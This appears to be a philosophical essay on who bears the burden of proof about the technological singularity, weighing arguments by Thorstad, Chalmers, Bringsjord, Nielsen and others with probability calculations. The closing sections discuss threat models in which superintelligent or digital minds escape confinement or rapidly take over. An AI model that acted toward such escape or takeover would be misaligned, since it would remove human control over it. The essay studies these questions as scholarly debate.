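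A person can think a disaster will probably not happen and still be right to prepare for it, just as people insure houses that they don't expect to burn down. Suppose that a precaution costs $1 and would certainly prevent a loss of $100. If the probability of the loss is *p*, the precaution saves $100*p* on average, so it is worth taking when *p* is above 1 percent. At 17 percent, it saves $17 on average. Chalmers appeals to a 1 percent chance of a singularity in a similar way.

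This partly answers Danaher, who wanted people to settle how likely a scenario must be before it counts. The threshold depends on what they would do about the scenario, so no single figure fits every case. A precaution that costs 1 but works only half the time is worth taking if the scenario's probability is above 2 percent. One that always works but costs 30 is worth taking only above 30 percent, so a claim with a probability of 17 percent would not justify it. A weak claim about superintelligence might therefore justify a safety research programme but not a worldwide ban on computer chips.

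The calculation has to include any harm the precaution might cause. If the precaution works but also brings a separate 0.5 percent chance of a loss of 100, that adds an average loss of 0.5, so the precaution is worth taking only if the chance of the harm it prevents is above 1.5 percent. Pigliucci and Boudry warn that officials who ignore how likely a harm is can paralyse public policy, because someone can suspect almost any new thing of being harmful.

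The reasoning is least reliable when the probabilities are tiny and the losses enormous. If a precaution costs $1 and would avert a $1 trillion loss, it is worth taking whenever the chance of that loss is above one in a trillion. On this reasoning, anyone could demand almost any precaution by imagining a large enough disaster, and nobody could take them all. Blaise Pascal's wager, that people should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is eternal, has this form. Pigliucci and Boudry reply that a god might just as well forgive sceptics, or congratulate them on their critical thinking.

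The same reply works against precautions. Suppose that a ban on some line of research has a one in a billion chance of preventing a loss of a trillion. The ban then prevents an expected loss of 1,000. But if it also has a two in a billion chance of causing an equally large loss, it adds an expected loss of 2,000, and the calculation favors allowing the research. Nobody can tell a chance of one in a billion from two in a billion for an event that has never happened.

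Larger probabilities can be invented too. Some people say "1 percent" when they mean only that they can't rule something out, and the figure then carries no information. Weather forecasters can check their 1 percent forecasts by counting how many came true, but no one has such a record for superintelligence. A moderate estimate can be far too high and still justify a precaution. If the true probability is 1.7 percent rather than an estimated 17 percent, it is still worth spending $1 to prevent a $100 loss.

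## The case that proponents must demonstrate the singularity

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks everyone should start with a low prior for the singularity and keep its probability low until proponents supply strong evidence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he takes the hypothesis to be that self-improving machines will gain general intelligence at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control humanity's future. He calls this an extraordinary claim and says its advocates therefore "owe us many excellent reasons" to believe it.

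### Why Thorstad calls the claim extraordinary

Thorstad uses "extraordinary" to mean implausible, which he defines as having a low prior probability. He objects to how much growth the singularity requires. If intelligence grew by 2 percent a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would still take 20 years. Most proponents expect faster growth. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

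Even if machine intelligence is growing quickly now, advocates also have to show that it will keep doing so until it has increased by many factors of ten. Thorstad points out that many quantities grow quickly for a time and then level off, as the world's population did after von Foerster published his equation.

Thorstad rightly adds that it isn't enough to show that such growth is physically possible, or that the evidence doesn't rule it out. It is physically possible for a town's population to double every year for a decade, but that alone wouldn't justify building a thousand schools.

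Thorstad finds that the best-known defences fall short of this standard. Bostrom suggested that a single software insight might produce superintelligence. Thorstad agrees that it might, but says Bostrom gives no evidence that it is likely. Chalmers proposed that more intelligent designers always produce proportionately more intelligent systems, and supported this by comparing Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person. Thorstad replies that one observation from the earliest days of computing can't show that the relationship would hold through many generations of machines.

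But Thorstad defines "extraordinary" as "improbable to begin with", so calling the singularity extraordinary just asserts that it is improbable. The rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence doesn't establish that the prior probability is low, so he needs separate reasons for thinking it is. His two reasons are that the claim is very strong and that rapid growth usually slows down.

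The first reason shows only that the singularity is no more probable than the weaker claims it implies. A strong claim can still be very likely. "The Sun will rise every day for the next thousand years" is much stronger than "The Sun will rise tomorrow", but both are almost certain.

The second reason is better, but it is easy to count twice. Thorstad gives five reasons for scepticism. The first is that the claim is extraordinary, and another is that good ideas become harder to find. Someone who sets a prior of 2 percent because ideas become harder to find can't then lower it again for the same reason.

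### Whether long acceleration is unusual

A reader of *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, objected that the world economy has grown roughly hyperbolically over the long run. If so, expecting the pattern to continue is not obviously extraordinary.

The economist David Roodman studied this pattern for the foundation Open Philanthropy in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), using estimates of the world's total output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The first estimate, $1.6 billion a year at 1990 prices, was calculated by assuming that 4 million people lived on $400 each. By 2019 output had reached $73.6 trillion, about 46,000 times as much. It had doubled since 2000, whereas early doublings must have taken thousands of years.

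Roodman fitted an equation in which growth can speed up as the economy gets larger and random events can help or hinder it. He ran it forward 10,000 times from 2019. According to the fitted equation, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way.

He also explains how such acceleration could come about. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people invest enough of that output to double the labour, capital and skills. If technology stays the same, output doubles to 2. If they also double technology, they get twice as much out of the other inputs, so output rises to 4.

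They now have four times as much to invest. In the next generation they can triple every input, including technology, which raises output ninefold to 36. After one more generation it reaches 1,764. If technology had not changed, output would have followed ordinary exponential growth, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8.

Korotayev, in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Development*, also finds that the world's population grew hyperbolically until the 1970s, while its output followed a steeper hyperbolic curve. He attributes both to a feedback loop in which technology supported more people, who then improved the technology.

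But the pattern is less regular than it looks. When Roodman fitted his equation only to earlier data and used it to predict later output, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 percent of the simulations. Output since 1990 has been low relative to the predictions. So growth sped up more abruptly in the nineteenth century than the equation predicts, and has recently been slower and steadier.

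The equation gives a one in 10^69 chance that output will never become infinite. That probability holds only if the equation is correct, and the recent slowdown is a reason to doubt that it is. Roodman interprets the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable and might surge or collapse, and he does not expect output to become infinite.

An economy could also grow explosively by using billions of machines no more intelligent than people. The reader who raised the objection accepted this, but thought that a large rise in machine intelligence would be unsurprising if output were exploding. That is reasonable, and Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of such an explosion. The objection therefore shows that acceleration across many factors of ten has happened before, but not that machine intelligence will accelerate in the same way.

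### How the choice of past cases changes the burden

Thorstad and his critic disagree about the reference class, the set of past cases to compare the singularity with. Two people can get very different priors from the same history by dividing it up differently.

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that economic growth will jump to a much faster rate within the next hundred years. She counts two such jumps since 10,000 BCE, one from farming and one from industry. Two jumps in 120 centuries gives a chance of about 1.7 percent per century.

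She could instead count doublings of output. A 46,000-fold increase is about 15 doublings, and two jumps in that span give a chance of about 13 percent per doubling. If output keeps doubling every 19 years or so, it will double about five times in the next hundred years. The chance of no jump in any of those doublings is (13/15)^5, or 49 percent, which leaves a 51 percent chance of at least one.

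| Unit of history | Prior for the next hundred years | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 50 percent | Probability after evidence with a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries | 1.7% | 59 | 25% |
| Doublings of output | 51% | about 1 | 95% |

If she counts centuries, she will tell proponents that they have a heavy burden. If she counts doublings, neither side starts with an advantage.

Two jumps are too few to give a precise rate on either method, but how growth works can help her choose between them. If jumps simply happen from time to time, she should count centuries. If they happen because people have new ideas, and larger economies support more people who work on ideas, she should count doublings, because she can infer little about a century with millions of researchers from a century of the Stone Age. Roodman's explanation of growth supports counting doublings, although the slowdown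 since 1990 is a reason not to rely too much on that explanation.

Thorstad compares the predicted growth with that of quantities whose fast growth later slowed, such as population and the number of transistors on a chip. This reference class is also reasonable, but he gives examples rather than a count. To get a prior from it, someone would have to list fast-growing quantities without first checking how their growth ended, and then count how many kept accelerating.

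The forecaster can combine the classes, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is to be the right one. If she thinks there is a 75 percent chance that centuries are the right unit and a 25 percent chance that doublings are, her prior is 0.75 × 1.7% + 0.25 × 51%, or about 14 percent. If she also thinks that only half of such jumps would involve machines far more intelligent than people, the prior falls to 7 percent. Proponents would then need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 13 to bring her to even odds.

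That is a burden, so Thorstad is right that proponents must provide evidence, but it is much smaller than 59. A prior of 1 or 2 percent is reasonable only if one is nearly certain that the less favourable class is the right one, and Thorstad does not show that it is.

### Whether believers rely on faith

*Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello, 2012) sets a different standard, based on what a believer must be able to produce. It argues that people who expect the singularity within a century are fideists, meaning they believe it on faith. It does not conclude that the singularity won't happen.

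Their argument concerns events that are "weighty, unseen, and temporally removed", such as miracles that happened long ago or a singularity that has yet to happen. They think that a rational person who believes in such an event must have at least one of two things to hand:

- *A rationalist argument*, which is logically valid and has premises that are at least probable. In the strictest version, which the authors favour, it must be a proof from premises that are certain.
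- *Empiricist support*, which means direct sense perception of the thing in question, perhaps extended by a valid argument.

Anyone who believes without either is a fideist. The authors then test Chalmers's version of Good's argument:

1. There will be AI as intelligent as people.
2. If there is, there will be AI more intelligent than people.
3. If there is, there will be superintelligence.

The premises logically imply that there will be superintelligence, so the authors examine the premises. They use a scale by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, whose top four levels are "certain", "evident" (roughly, what people can see in front of them), "beyond reasonable doubt" and "probable".

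They argue that the first premise is neither certain nor beyond reasonable doubt, because human minds might process information in ways that no ordinary computer can, and nobody has ruled this out beyond reasonable doubt. They also argue that the premise is not evident, because nobody could see human-level AI coming. In 2012, they wrote, a bright toddler used language far better than any machine, and no machine could take a mathematical description of a simple function and write a program to compute it. An earlier abstract by Bringsjord and Bringsjord counted the toddler's superiority as evidence against the singularity.

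That leaves the possibility that the premises are merely probable. The authors doubt even this, because people had been working on mechanical reasoning, in a broad sense, since Aristotle without building a machine that matches a mediocre programmer. They admit that this "isn't much of an argument", but add that anyone who expects machines more intelligent than people must know what the difference would consist of. They searched the literature for an account of it and found none.

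In his reply, which follows the chapter in the same book, Vinge wrote that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics. He argued that scientists should combine reasoning with observations and experiments designed to disprove as much as possible. Technology forecasters can rarely do this, so he recommended that they draw up several scenarios and watch for signs of which one is coming true. To address the missing difference, he suggested imagining a machine that can pass for a person in conversation and running it much faster. He called this "weak superhumanity" and thought superhuman intelligence would involve much more than speed.

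Vinge is right about the standard. Suppose an epidemiologist predicts that a virus nobody has yet seen will cause a pandemic within the next century. The event is weighty, unseen and far off. She can't prove her forecast from premises that are certain, and she can't perceive the virus. Under the authors' preferred version of the standard, her forecast rests on faith, as would almost any other serious forecast about the distant future.

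Someone who predicts another pandemic can meet the weakest version of this demand by arguing that new viruses have caused pandemics in every recent century and will probably continue to do so. A proponent of the singularity can meet it in the same way if his premises are probable. Requiring a logically valid argument excludes neither forecast, because anyone can make the argument for a forecast valid by adding a premise that the past is a good guide. Whether that premise is probable remains an ordinary question about evidence.

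The weakest version is also too lenient in one respect. Suppose Chalmers's first premise has a 60 percent chance of being true, and each of the next two has a 60 percent chance if the previous steps have happened. Each premise is probable, but the chance that all three steps happen is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent. A person could therefore meet the standard and still believe something that will probably not happen. Someone who only gives the singularity a 22 percent chance avoids this mistake and does not need faith.

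The demand that proponents account for the difference in intelligence is too strict. A person can know that Kasparov plays better chess than she does without being able to explain how. The demand would require proponents to name functions that the more intelligent machine could compute and people could not. But if people are a kind of general-purpose computer, a machine could surpass everyone at every task without computing any function that people couldn't compute with enough time and paper.

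Vinge was less convincing when he defended faith. He said that some fideism is fine, because entrepreneurs without any would produce fewer wonderful innovations. An inventor may work harder if she is sure of success, but forecasters, like her bank, should still look at how often such inventions fail.

The chapter's factual claims are also outdated. Machines now converse fluently and write programs from informal descriptions. If a toddler's superiority over machines counted as evidence against the singularity, the loss of that superiority should count as evidence for it.

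### Undefined terms

Before Bringsjord and his co-authors, Massimo Pigliucci had also complained that proponents failed to explain what they meant. Pigliucci, who later wrote with Boudry about the burden of proof, heard Chalmers lecture on the singularity in New York in 2009 and objected that Chalmers had not defined AI or the two higher levels he called AI+ and AI++. When audience members raised the problem of intelligence, Chalmers said his argument needed only some quantity "G" related to cognitive abilities. Pigliucci thought this left everything important unspecified, and that anyone making a novel claim has to give positive reasons for it.

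In his 2010 paper, Chalmers compares humans with mice to indicate an enormous difference in intelligence, but the comparison provides no way to measure that difference. Ordinary intelligence tests can't measure whether something is "a thousand times more intelligent" either, because an IQ score only shows how a person compares with the rest of the population. A score of 140 does not mean twice as much intelligence as a score of 70.

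The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Thorstad points out that if intelligence rises in proportion to the number of transistors, computers became 33 million times more intelligent in those 50 years. Anyone who claims this has to explain what "intelligent" means and why a further thousandfold increase would give a machine extraordinary powers.

But Thorstad does not think the problem of definition defeats the hypothesis. In an October 2025 interview for Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he said Chalmers had answered it well. Proponents can combine a hundred tests of reasoning and other abilities, and predict that machines' scores will rise at an accelerating rate until they are far above any human's. The prediction is no less alarming if these abilities aren't really intelligence.

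Proponents can be more precise. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) defines an AI singularity as a measure of capability growing to infinity in a finite time, and proposes tests that use data on electrical power, bandwidth and benchmark scores. This meets Pigliucci's demand for a definition, but it excludes most of what Good, Vinge and Chalmers were worried about, because no real machine can reach infinity. A definition that covers their worries would have to specify a finite level of ability and a period in which machines will reach it.

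### When a retreat is evasion

In the same interview, Thorstad complained that some defenders respond to his paper by saying they never claimed so much. They defend a "weak singularity hypothesis", in which AI improves until it reaches a human-like level of general ability. They no longer insist that growth will accelerate or that machines will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks they use the word "weak" to "backpedal". He said everyone agreed on the strong version until recently, and cited a 2012 anthology whose editors had set it out.

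Thorstad overstates how much agreement there was. Good gave no growth rate in 1965, and neither of the two points Vinge still defended in 1998 requires hyperbolic growth. So someone who defends a weaker claim today has not necessarily abandoned a stronger one.

People who retreat to a weaker claim make their position easier to defend, but they are being evasive if they keep the conclusions they drew from the stronger claim without a new argument. Suppose a campaigner says AI will become superintelligent within days, so whichever laboratory gets there first will control the world. When challenged, she says she only meant that AI will speed up research over several years. If she keeps warning that the first laboratory will control the world, she is evading the objection, because several years would give its rivals time to catch up. She would be correcting her view if she withdrew the warning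 or found a new argument for it.

Thorstad argues that people who give up the strong hypothesis but still expect AI to cause a global catastrophe need new arguments on three points. They have to explain how AI could gain control when others have more time to react, how less powerful machines could do so much damage, and why people should act now if the danger is further away. The list is a useful check on whether someone has actually given up the hypothesis.

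Proponents can also retreat to a claim so weak that it could hardly be false, such as "AI will go on improving." People learn very little from it. A genuine correction leaves a prediction that could fail, such as that AI will at least double the pace of AI research within five years.

Some recent defenders say openly what they are giving up. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but argues that self-improving AI could still quickly become much more dangerous. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, distinguish a weak version from a strong one and defend both. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and has much better arguments behind it. They can't assume that the strong version's consequences also follow from the weak one, but because they say which version they are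 defending, critics can check whether they make that assumption.

Critics can make the opposite mistake by refuting the strong version and then acting as if they had refuted every version. In the interview, Thorstad regretted that charities had moved money from global health to the risk of human extinction from AI. Even a successful case against hyperbolic growth would not show that the charities were wrong, because the weaker claims might justify some of the spending. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that proponents have not examined the assumptions behind the singularity in detail, but considers the subject worth discussing even if the probability is very low. Thorstad accepts that critics must answer the weaker arguments separately. He commends writers who argue that AI is dangerous without assuming an intelligence explosion, although he thinks they have not yet proved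 their case.

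## The case that critics must refute it

When proponents of the singularity say that the burden of proof lies with critics, they may be demanding any of three things:

- Critics must disprove the singularity.
- Critics must say which premise of the argument for it they reject.
- Critics who give it a very low probability must justify that probability.

A proponent who demands a disproof and counts the lack of one as support is arguing from ignorance. The computer scientist William Rapaport comes close to this in *Will AI Succeed?*, his half of a planned debate book with Selmer Bringsjord. He argues that only a logical or mathematical proof could show that some part of human thought is beyond computers. No such proof has won general acceptance, so he sees "no logical reason" to think that AI won't eventually match human intelligence.

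He is right if he means only that nobody has shown human-level AI to be impossible. But that is no reason to expect anyone to build it. Nobody has shown that a bridge from Ireland to Canada is impossible either. Critics may also have practical reasons for doubt, such as the cost.

It is more reasonable to ask critics which premise they reject, and Chalmers wrote his 2010 paper partly to make them answer.

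### What Chalmers asks critics to deny

Chalmers hoped that a formal argument would show exactly what opponents have to deny, so that people could then assess the costs of denying it. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. His argument runs:

1. People will build AI within centuries.
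2. Once AI exists, it will lead to AI+ within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, it will lead to AI++ within decades.
4. So AI++ will exist within a few centuries.

Chalmers attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to every line of his argument, to allow for events such as disasters and bans. He also chose a conservative timescale. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not by 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. A critic who rejects only Kurzweil's dates can therefore accept every premise.

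Chalmers calls the first step the equivalence premise and gives two arguments for it. One is that the brain is a machine, people will be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and such a simulation would be AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discussed a weakness in the argument from evolution in their commentary on Chalmers's paper. Anyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves must live somewhere it did evolve. People would find themselves on such a planet whether intelligence arises on one planet in ten or one in a trillion, so their own existence is weak evidence of how hard it was to produce. In his 2012 reply to the commentators, Chalmers thought such worries raised enough doubt that the case should rest mainly on the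 argument from brain simulation.

Some philosophers and scientists reject the equivalence premise. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that the argument doesn't require AI to be an ordinary computer, so engineers could build a machine that uses the same processes. The philosopher John Searle objects that a simulated brain might behave intelligently without having a mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since machines that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

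The second step, the extension premise, depends on how people first produce AI. Chalmers expects them to use an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Most computer programs and learning algorithms are extendible, but human reproduction isn't, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent. Brain simulation may not be extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers thinks it would still help researchers find an extendible method.

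The third step, the amplification premise, is Good's intelligence explosion. Chalmers argues that if the first AI+ exceeds its creator's intelligence by δ, it can create a machine that exceeds its own by at least δ, that the new machine can do the same, and so on up to AI++. His argument relies on a "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis has to hold only until the machines reach AI++. If each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, and AI++ means 100 times the human level, 49 generations are enough, because 1.1^49 is about 107.

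Those percentages require a scale of intelligence, and Chalmers admits that the argument can succeed on one scale and fail on another. He therefore restricts it to scales that fit ordinary judgments reasonably well. He also offers a version that doesn't mention intelligence. It needs an ability, such as programming, that helps machines create machines with more of that ability and that brings other abilities people care about, such as doing science.

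### What "absent defeaters" excuses

In a post that IEET republished about Chalmers's 2009 lecture, Pigliucci took "absent defeaters" to mean absent anything that might get in the way. On that reading, the conclusion is nearly trivial, because it means that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it, which is also true of a city on Mars.

The 2010 paper defines a defeater more narrowly, as something that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Nuclear war, a government ban, or a machine's unwillingness to build its successor would be a defeater. But if AI+ machines tried as hard as they could and managed only tiny improvements, the obstacle would be insufficient capacity, which doesn't count as a defeater, and the amplification premise would be false. This is why Chalmers thinks the conclusion is strong enough to be interesting.

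Chalmers acknowledges that the boundary is blurred in one place. Suppose an AI+ designs a much better machine, but nobody can make enough chips to build it. A proponent could call the shortage a defeater and keep the premise, while a critic could say that without the chips, the AI+ never had the capacity to create its successor. Unless they agree in advance how to classify shortages, a proponent can explain away almost any failure.

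Someone can also accept the whole argument and still expect no superintelligence. If she is 80 percent confident that it will arrive without defeaters, but thinks there is a 60 percent chance of a defeater that permanently prevents it, she should put its probability at 0.8 × 0.4, or 32 percent. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people would be unwilling to build such machines or would decide to prevent them.

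He did not put the whole burden on critics. He wrote that opponents need to make clear where the case fails, and that proponents need to argue that it won't fail there. He listed these possibilities:

- *Structural obstacles.* Human intelligence may be close to the highest level possible, people may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or the gains may shrink with each generation.
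- *Correlation obstacles.* Machines may become much better at designing machines without becoming better at much else.
- *Manifestation obstacles.* These are the defeaters, such as disasters, shortages and bans.

### Critics who accepted the challenge

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published the commentaries on Chalmers's paper. In *Introduction*, Awret (2012) matched several of them to the premises they attack. Arkady Plotnitsky, for example, held that nobody can simulate the brain's smallest physical processes as closely as the equivalence premise requires.

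Chalmers answered him by appealing to the timescale. He expected people to be able to simulate individual cells and their connections by the end of this century. He allowed another century for whatever else in the brain matters to intelligence, and a third century for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these "seat-of-the-pants estimates are not science".

Allowing three centuries makes the premise easier to defend but the conclusion less striking. Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that scores have been rising by about three points a decade, or 90 points in 300 years, which would take people to the level of AI+ at best, far short of AI++.

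The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to the amplification premise, pointing out that if successive increases in intelligence shrink exponentially, their total approaches a limit. For example, if the first machine gains 10 points of intelligence, the next 5, the next 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds 20, however many machines there are.

Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked δ, the fixed minimum amount by which Chalmers had defined each new machine as exceeding its creator. Under that definition, the gains in the series cannot shrink towards zero. This answers the charge that the argument is invalid, but it doesn't establish that anyone will build such machines. That premise could be false if gains shrink as McDermott described, a possibility Chalmers had already listed among the structural obstacles.

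McDermott's point about limits is correct for gains that shrink exponentially, but Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that gains which shrink more slowly can add up without limit. The difference is large even when every series starts with a gain of 10 points:

| Gain in each generation | Total after 10 generations | Total after 1,000 generations | Limit | Generations needed to gain 100 points |
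|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the previous gain: 10, 5, 2.5, ... | 20.0 | 20 | 20 | Never |
| 5 percent less than the previous gain: 10, 9.5, 9.0, ... | 80 | 200 | 200 | 14 |
| 10 divided by the generation number: 10, 5, 3.3, ... | 29 | 75 | None | 12,367 |

If superintelligence requires a gain of 100 points and each generation takes a month, the second series reaches it in 14 months despite having a limit, while the third, which has no limit, takes about 1,030 years. To show that superintelligence is out of reach, McDermott would therefore have to prove that the gains converge to too low a total, not just that they converge. Chalmers needs the gains to stay large enough for long enough, and unlimited growth would not help him much if it took a million years to reach superintelligence.

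*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that experiments on self-improving AI have always produced modest gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off. McDermott's objection needs this kind of evidence for an early limit. But the amplification premise concerns machines more intelligent than any human, and the experiments used weaker ones, so they provide little evidence about whether the more intelligent machines would also level off.

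McDermott also argued that no method is extendible without limit. One version of this argument relied on the common belief that computers can't efficiently solve certain classes of very hard problems. He later agreed with two defenders of the intelligence explosion that he had set the standard too high, because machines could far outperform people without solving all such problems. Chalmers replied that his argument uses extendible methods only to get from AI to AI+, which needs a small improvement, and that he expected more intelligent machines to invent new methods afterwards.

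Chalmers thought that speed and numbers might be enough even if there were no better methods to find. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years, which is about 158 million times as fast. Such a being would be close to superintelligent, but imagining it is not evidence that anyone could build it.

Bringsjord, who had argued elsewhere that belief in the singularity rests on faith, tried in his commentary to show that one of the premises must be false. He relied on the theory of computation, which sorts machines by the problems they can solve in principle. No ordinary computer, however fast, can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop. A machine that could do this would belong to a higher class. Bringsjord argued that an ordinary machine can never create one of a higher class, so AI could never produce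 AI++. He also argued that humans belong to the higher class, so AI could never match them either.

Chalmers gave four replies:

1. Intelligence is not the same as computational class. If human minds belong to the ordinary class, then mice, apes and Einstein are all in it together, and there may be plenty of room above Einstein.
2. The theory limits what a computer can do with its own resources and digital inputs. A machine that can handle physical objects might assemble a higher-class machine from natural processes, if nature contains suitable ones.
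3. There is little reason to think that humans belong to the higher class.
4. If they do, something in nature must make this possible, and engineers might use the same thing in an artificial system.

The first reply is enough to defeat Bringsjord's main argument. A chess program from 1980 and a modern one belong to the same computational class, but the modern one would win every game. The other replies matter only if humans belong to the higher class, or if superintelligence requires belonging to it.

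### Whether a critic has to find the fault

McDermott's objection shows why it helps when critics name the premise they reject. His exchange with Chalmers made clear that settling their dispute required knowing how quickly the gains in intelligence would shrink. Thorstad also names the premise he rejects, which is that growth will be sustained and accelerating.

People can reasonably reject a conclusion before they find the mistake in the argument for it. A student who sees a proof that 1 equals 2 knows that it contains an error, even if she hasn't noticed the division by zero. She knows because her evidence that 1 doesn't equal 2 is much better than her evidence for any line of the proof. No critic has such good evidence against superintelligence. A critic may have weaker evidence, such as a long record of failed predictions about AI, which justifies lowering the probability of the conclusion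 but not calling it false.

A critic may also think each of the three premises is fairly likely but far from certain. Such a critic can reasonably doubt that all three are true without rejecting any one of them, and should answer "Which premise do you reject?" by giving a probability for each.

Another way to test an argument is to apply it to a different subject. At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience suggested to Chalmers that Good's reasoning would also predict a "teaching explosion". A superteacher would be someone whom people have taught to teach better than any existing teacher. Since teachers can teach others to teach, a superteacher could produce still better teachers, and education would far surpass what it is today.

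Hardly anyone expects this to happen, so something must be wrong with the argument. Chalmers doubted that people could extend ordinary teacher training far enough to produce a superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10 percent better can make her pupils 10 percent better at teaching. He also thought that the capacity of the human brain might limit the gains. These doubts concern extension and proportionality, which his own argument about AI also assumes. A proponent can reply that engineers can redesign a computer, while a teacher has to work with the brains her pupils already have. The parody doesn't refute Chalmers, but it shows that the claim that machines "could design even better machines" isn't enough to support an explosion without evidence about machines.

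### How low a probability can go

Many critics neither claim a disproof nor name a premise. They just say that the singularity is nonsense, which implies a very low probability. The physicist Michael Nielsen examined whether anyone could justify one in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*. He divided Vinge's prediction into three steps:

- A: Within 100 years, people build computers at least as intelligent as humans.
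- B: Those computers rapidly and repeatedly improve themselves until they are far more intelligent than humans.
- C: This transforms the world beyond recognition.

Each step requires the one before, so the probability of C is

p(C) = p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given B).

Nielsen then argued that reasonable people should avoid extreme probabilities for each step, because people tend to be overconfident. In a 1960 experiment, people who said they were 100 percent certain that they could spell a word got it right only 80 percent of the time. Nobody understood the brain or AI well, so Nielsen thought that anyone who gave human-level AI a 1 percent or a 99 percent chance was claiming an insight that nobody had.

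| | A | B given A | C given B | Singularity within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most sceptical reasonable person | 10% | 10% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Moderate sceptic | 20% | 20% | 30% | 1.2% |
| Moderate enthusiast | 80% | 80% | 80% | 51% |
| Most enthusiastic reasonable person | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% |

The highest result is about 365 times the lowest, so the calculation won't settle an argument between an enthusiast and a sceptic. Nielsen used it against people who think the probability is practically zero. Even the most sceptical person he considers reasonable gets one in 500, and only by being very sceptical about every step.

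This floor depends heavily on how many steps there are. If someone treats the singularity as a single event and applies Nielsen's widest range to it, the lowest reasonable probability is 10 percent. Dividing the same event into more steps makes the floor fall very quickly:

| Number of steps, each from 10% to 90% | Lowest result | Highest result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 73% |
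| 5 | 0.001% | 59% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 35% |

An anonymous reader raised this objection in the comments and proposed a longer chain, with separate steps for avoiding a catastrophe, writing the software, building the hardware and getting permission to run it. Nielsen replied that dividing an event into steps doesn't change its probability. Suppose that human-level machines must pass four further steps before anyone lets them operate freely, and that a sceptic gives each a probability of one half. These figures imply a probability of 15/16, or about 94 percent, that people would keep such machines locked up. Very few important technologies have stayed locked up for long, so Nielsen thought the sceptic should raise the probability of each step.

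Nielsen is right, but his reply weakens his own argument. If finer steps need higher probabilities, then being unsure about a step isn't enough to justify a range of 10 to 90 percent for it. For three equally likely steps to give an overall chance of at least 10 percent, each step needs a chance of at least 46 percent. Nielsen's floor of 0.2 percent therefore depends on what he knows about his three steps, and he has to defend those figures like anyone else.

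Another reader worried that the same method would assign a substantial probability to something like Russell's teapot. Nielsen answered that a teapot orbiting Saturn is extremely unlikely, because very few spacecraft have gone there and engineers would have noticed the extra weight. So he accepts very low probabilities when we know how something would have to happen.

People can also justify a very low probability without such knowledge if they have a large record of similar cases. A bank that has lent to thousands of new companies can say that the next applicant is very unlikely to found the largest company in the world, without deeply understanding the applicant's invention. A critic of the singularity would need a comparable record, and people disagree about which past cases are similar.

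The strength of the evidence a critic needs can be calculated, just as it can for a proponent. Suppose a critic first gives the singularity a probability of 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, and later lowers it to 0.1 percent, or 1 to 999. To justify that change, she needs evidence that is 111 times as probable if there will be no singularity as if there will be one. Proponents can fairly ask her what that evidence is, or, if she started at 0.1 percent, why she started there.

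### When one advantage might be enough

Nielsen's steps all have to happen, so adding a genuinely new requirement lowers the total. In an online discussion of what would count as evidence against the singularity, one participant turned this structure around. He listed advantages that digital minds might have over human ones, any of which might matter by itself. To exclude a rapid takeover by such minds, he argued, a critic would need strong evidence against at least six of them:

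- faster processors
- more processors working at once
- better algorithms
- new mental abilities
- the ability to copy minds
- the ability to transfer skills from one mind to another

If each of the six has a 10 percent chance of being enough for a rapid takeover, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one is enough is 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47 percent. A critic who refutes only one of them lowers that chance only to about 41 percent.

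But the chances are not independent. A chip shortage, for instance, would limit faster processing, parallel processing and copying at once. If all six advantages always succeeded or failed together, the chance that at least one succeeds would be only 10 percent. The 10 percent figures also need support, since an advantage may be real but far too small to let machines take over quickly. Another participant replied that processor speeds had stopped rising years earlier, that computing power takes time to build, and that much of what a worker knows is specific to one job, which limits the value of copies.

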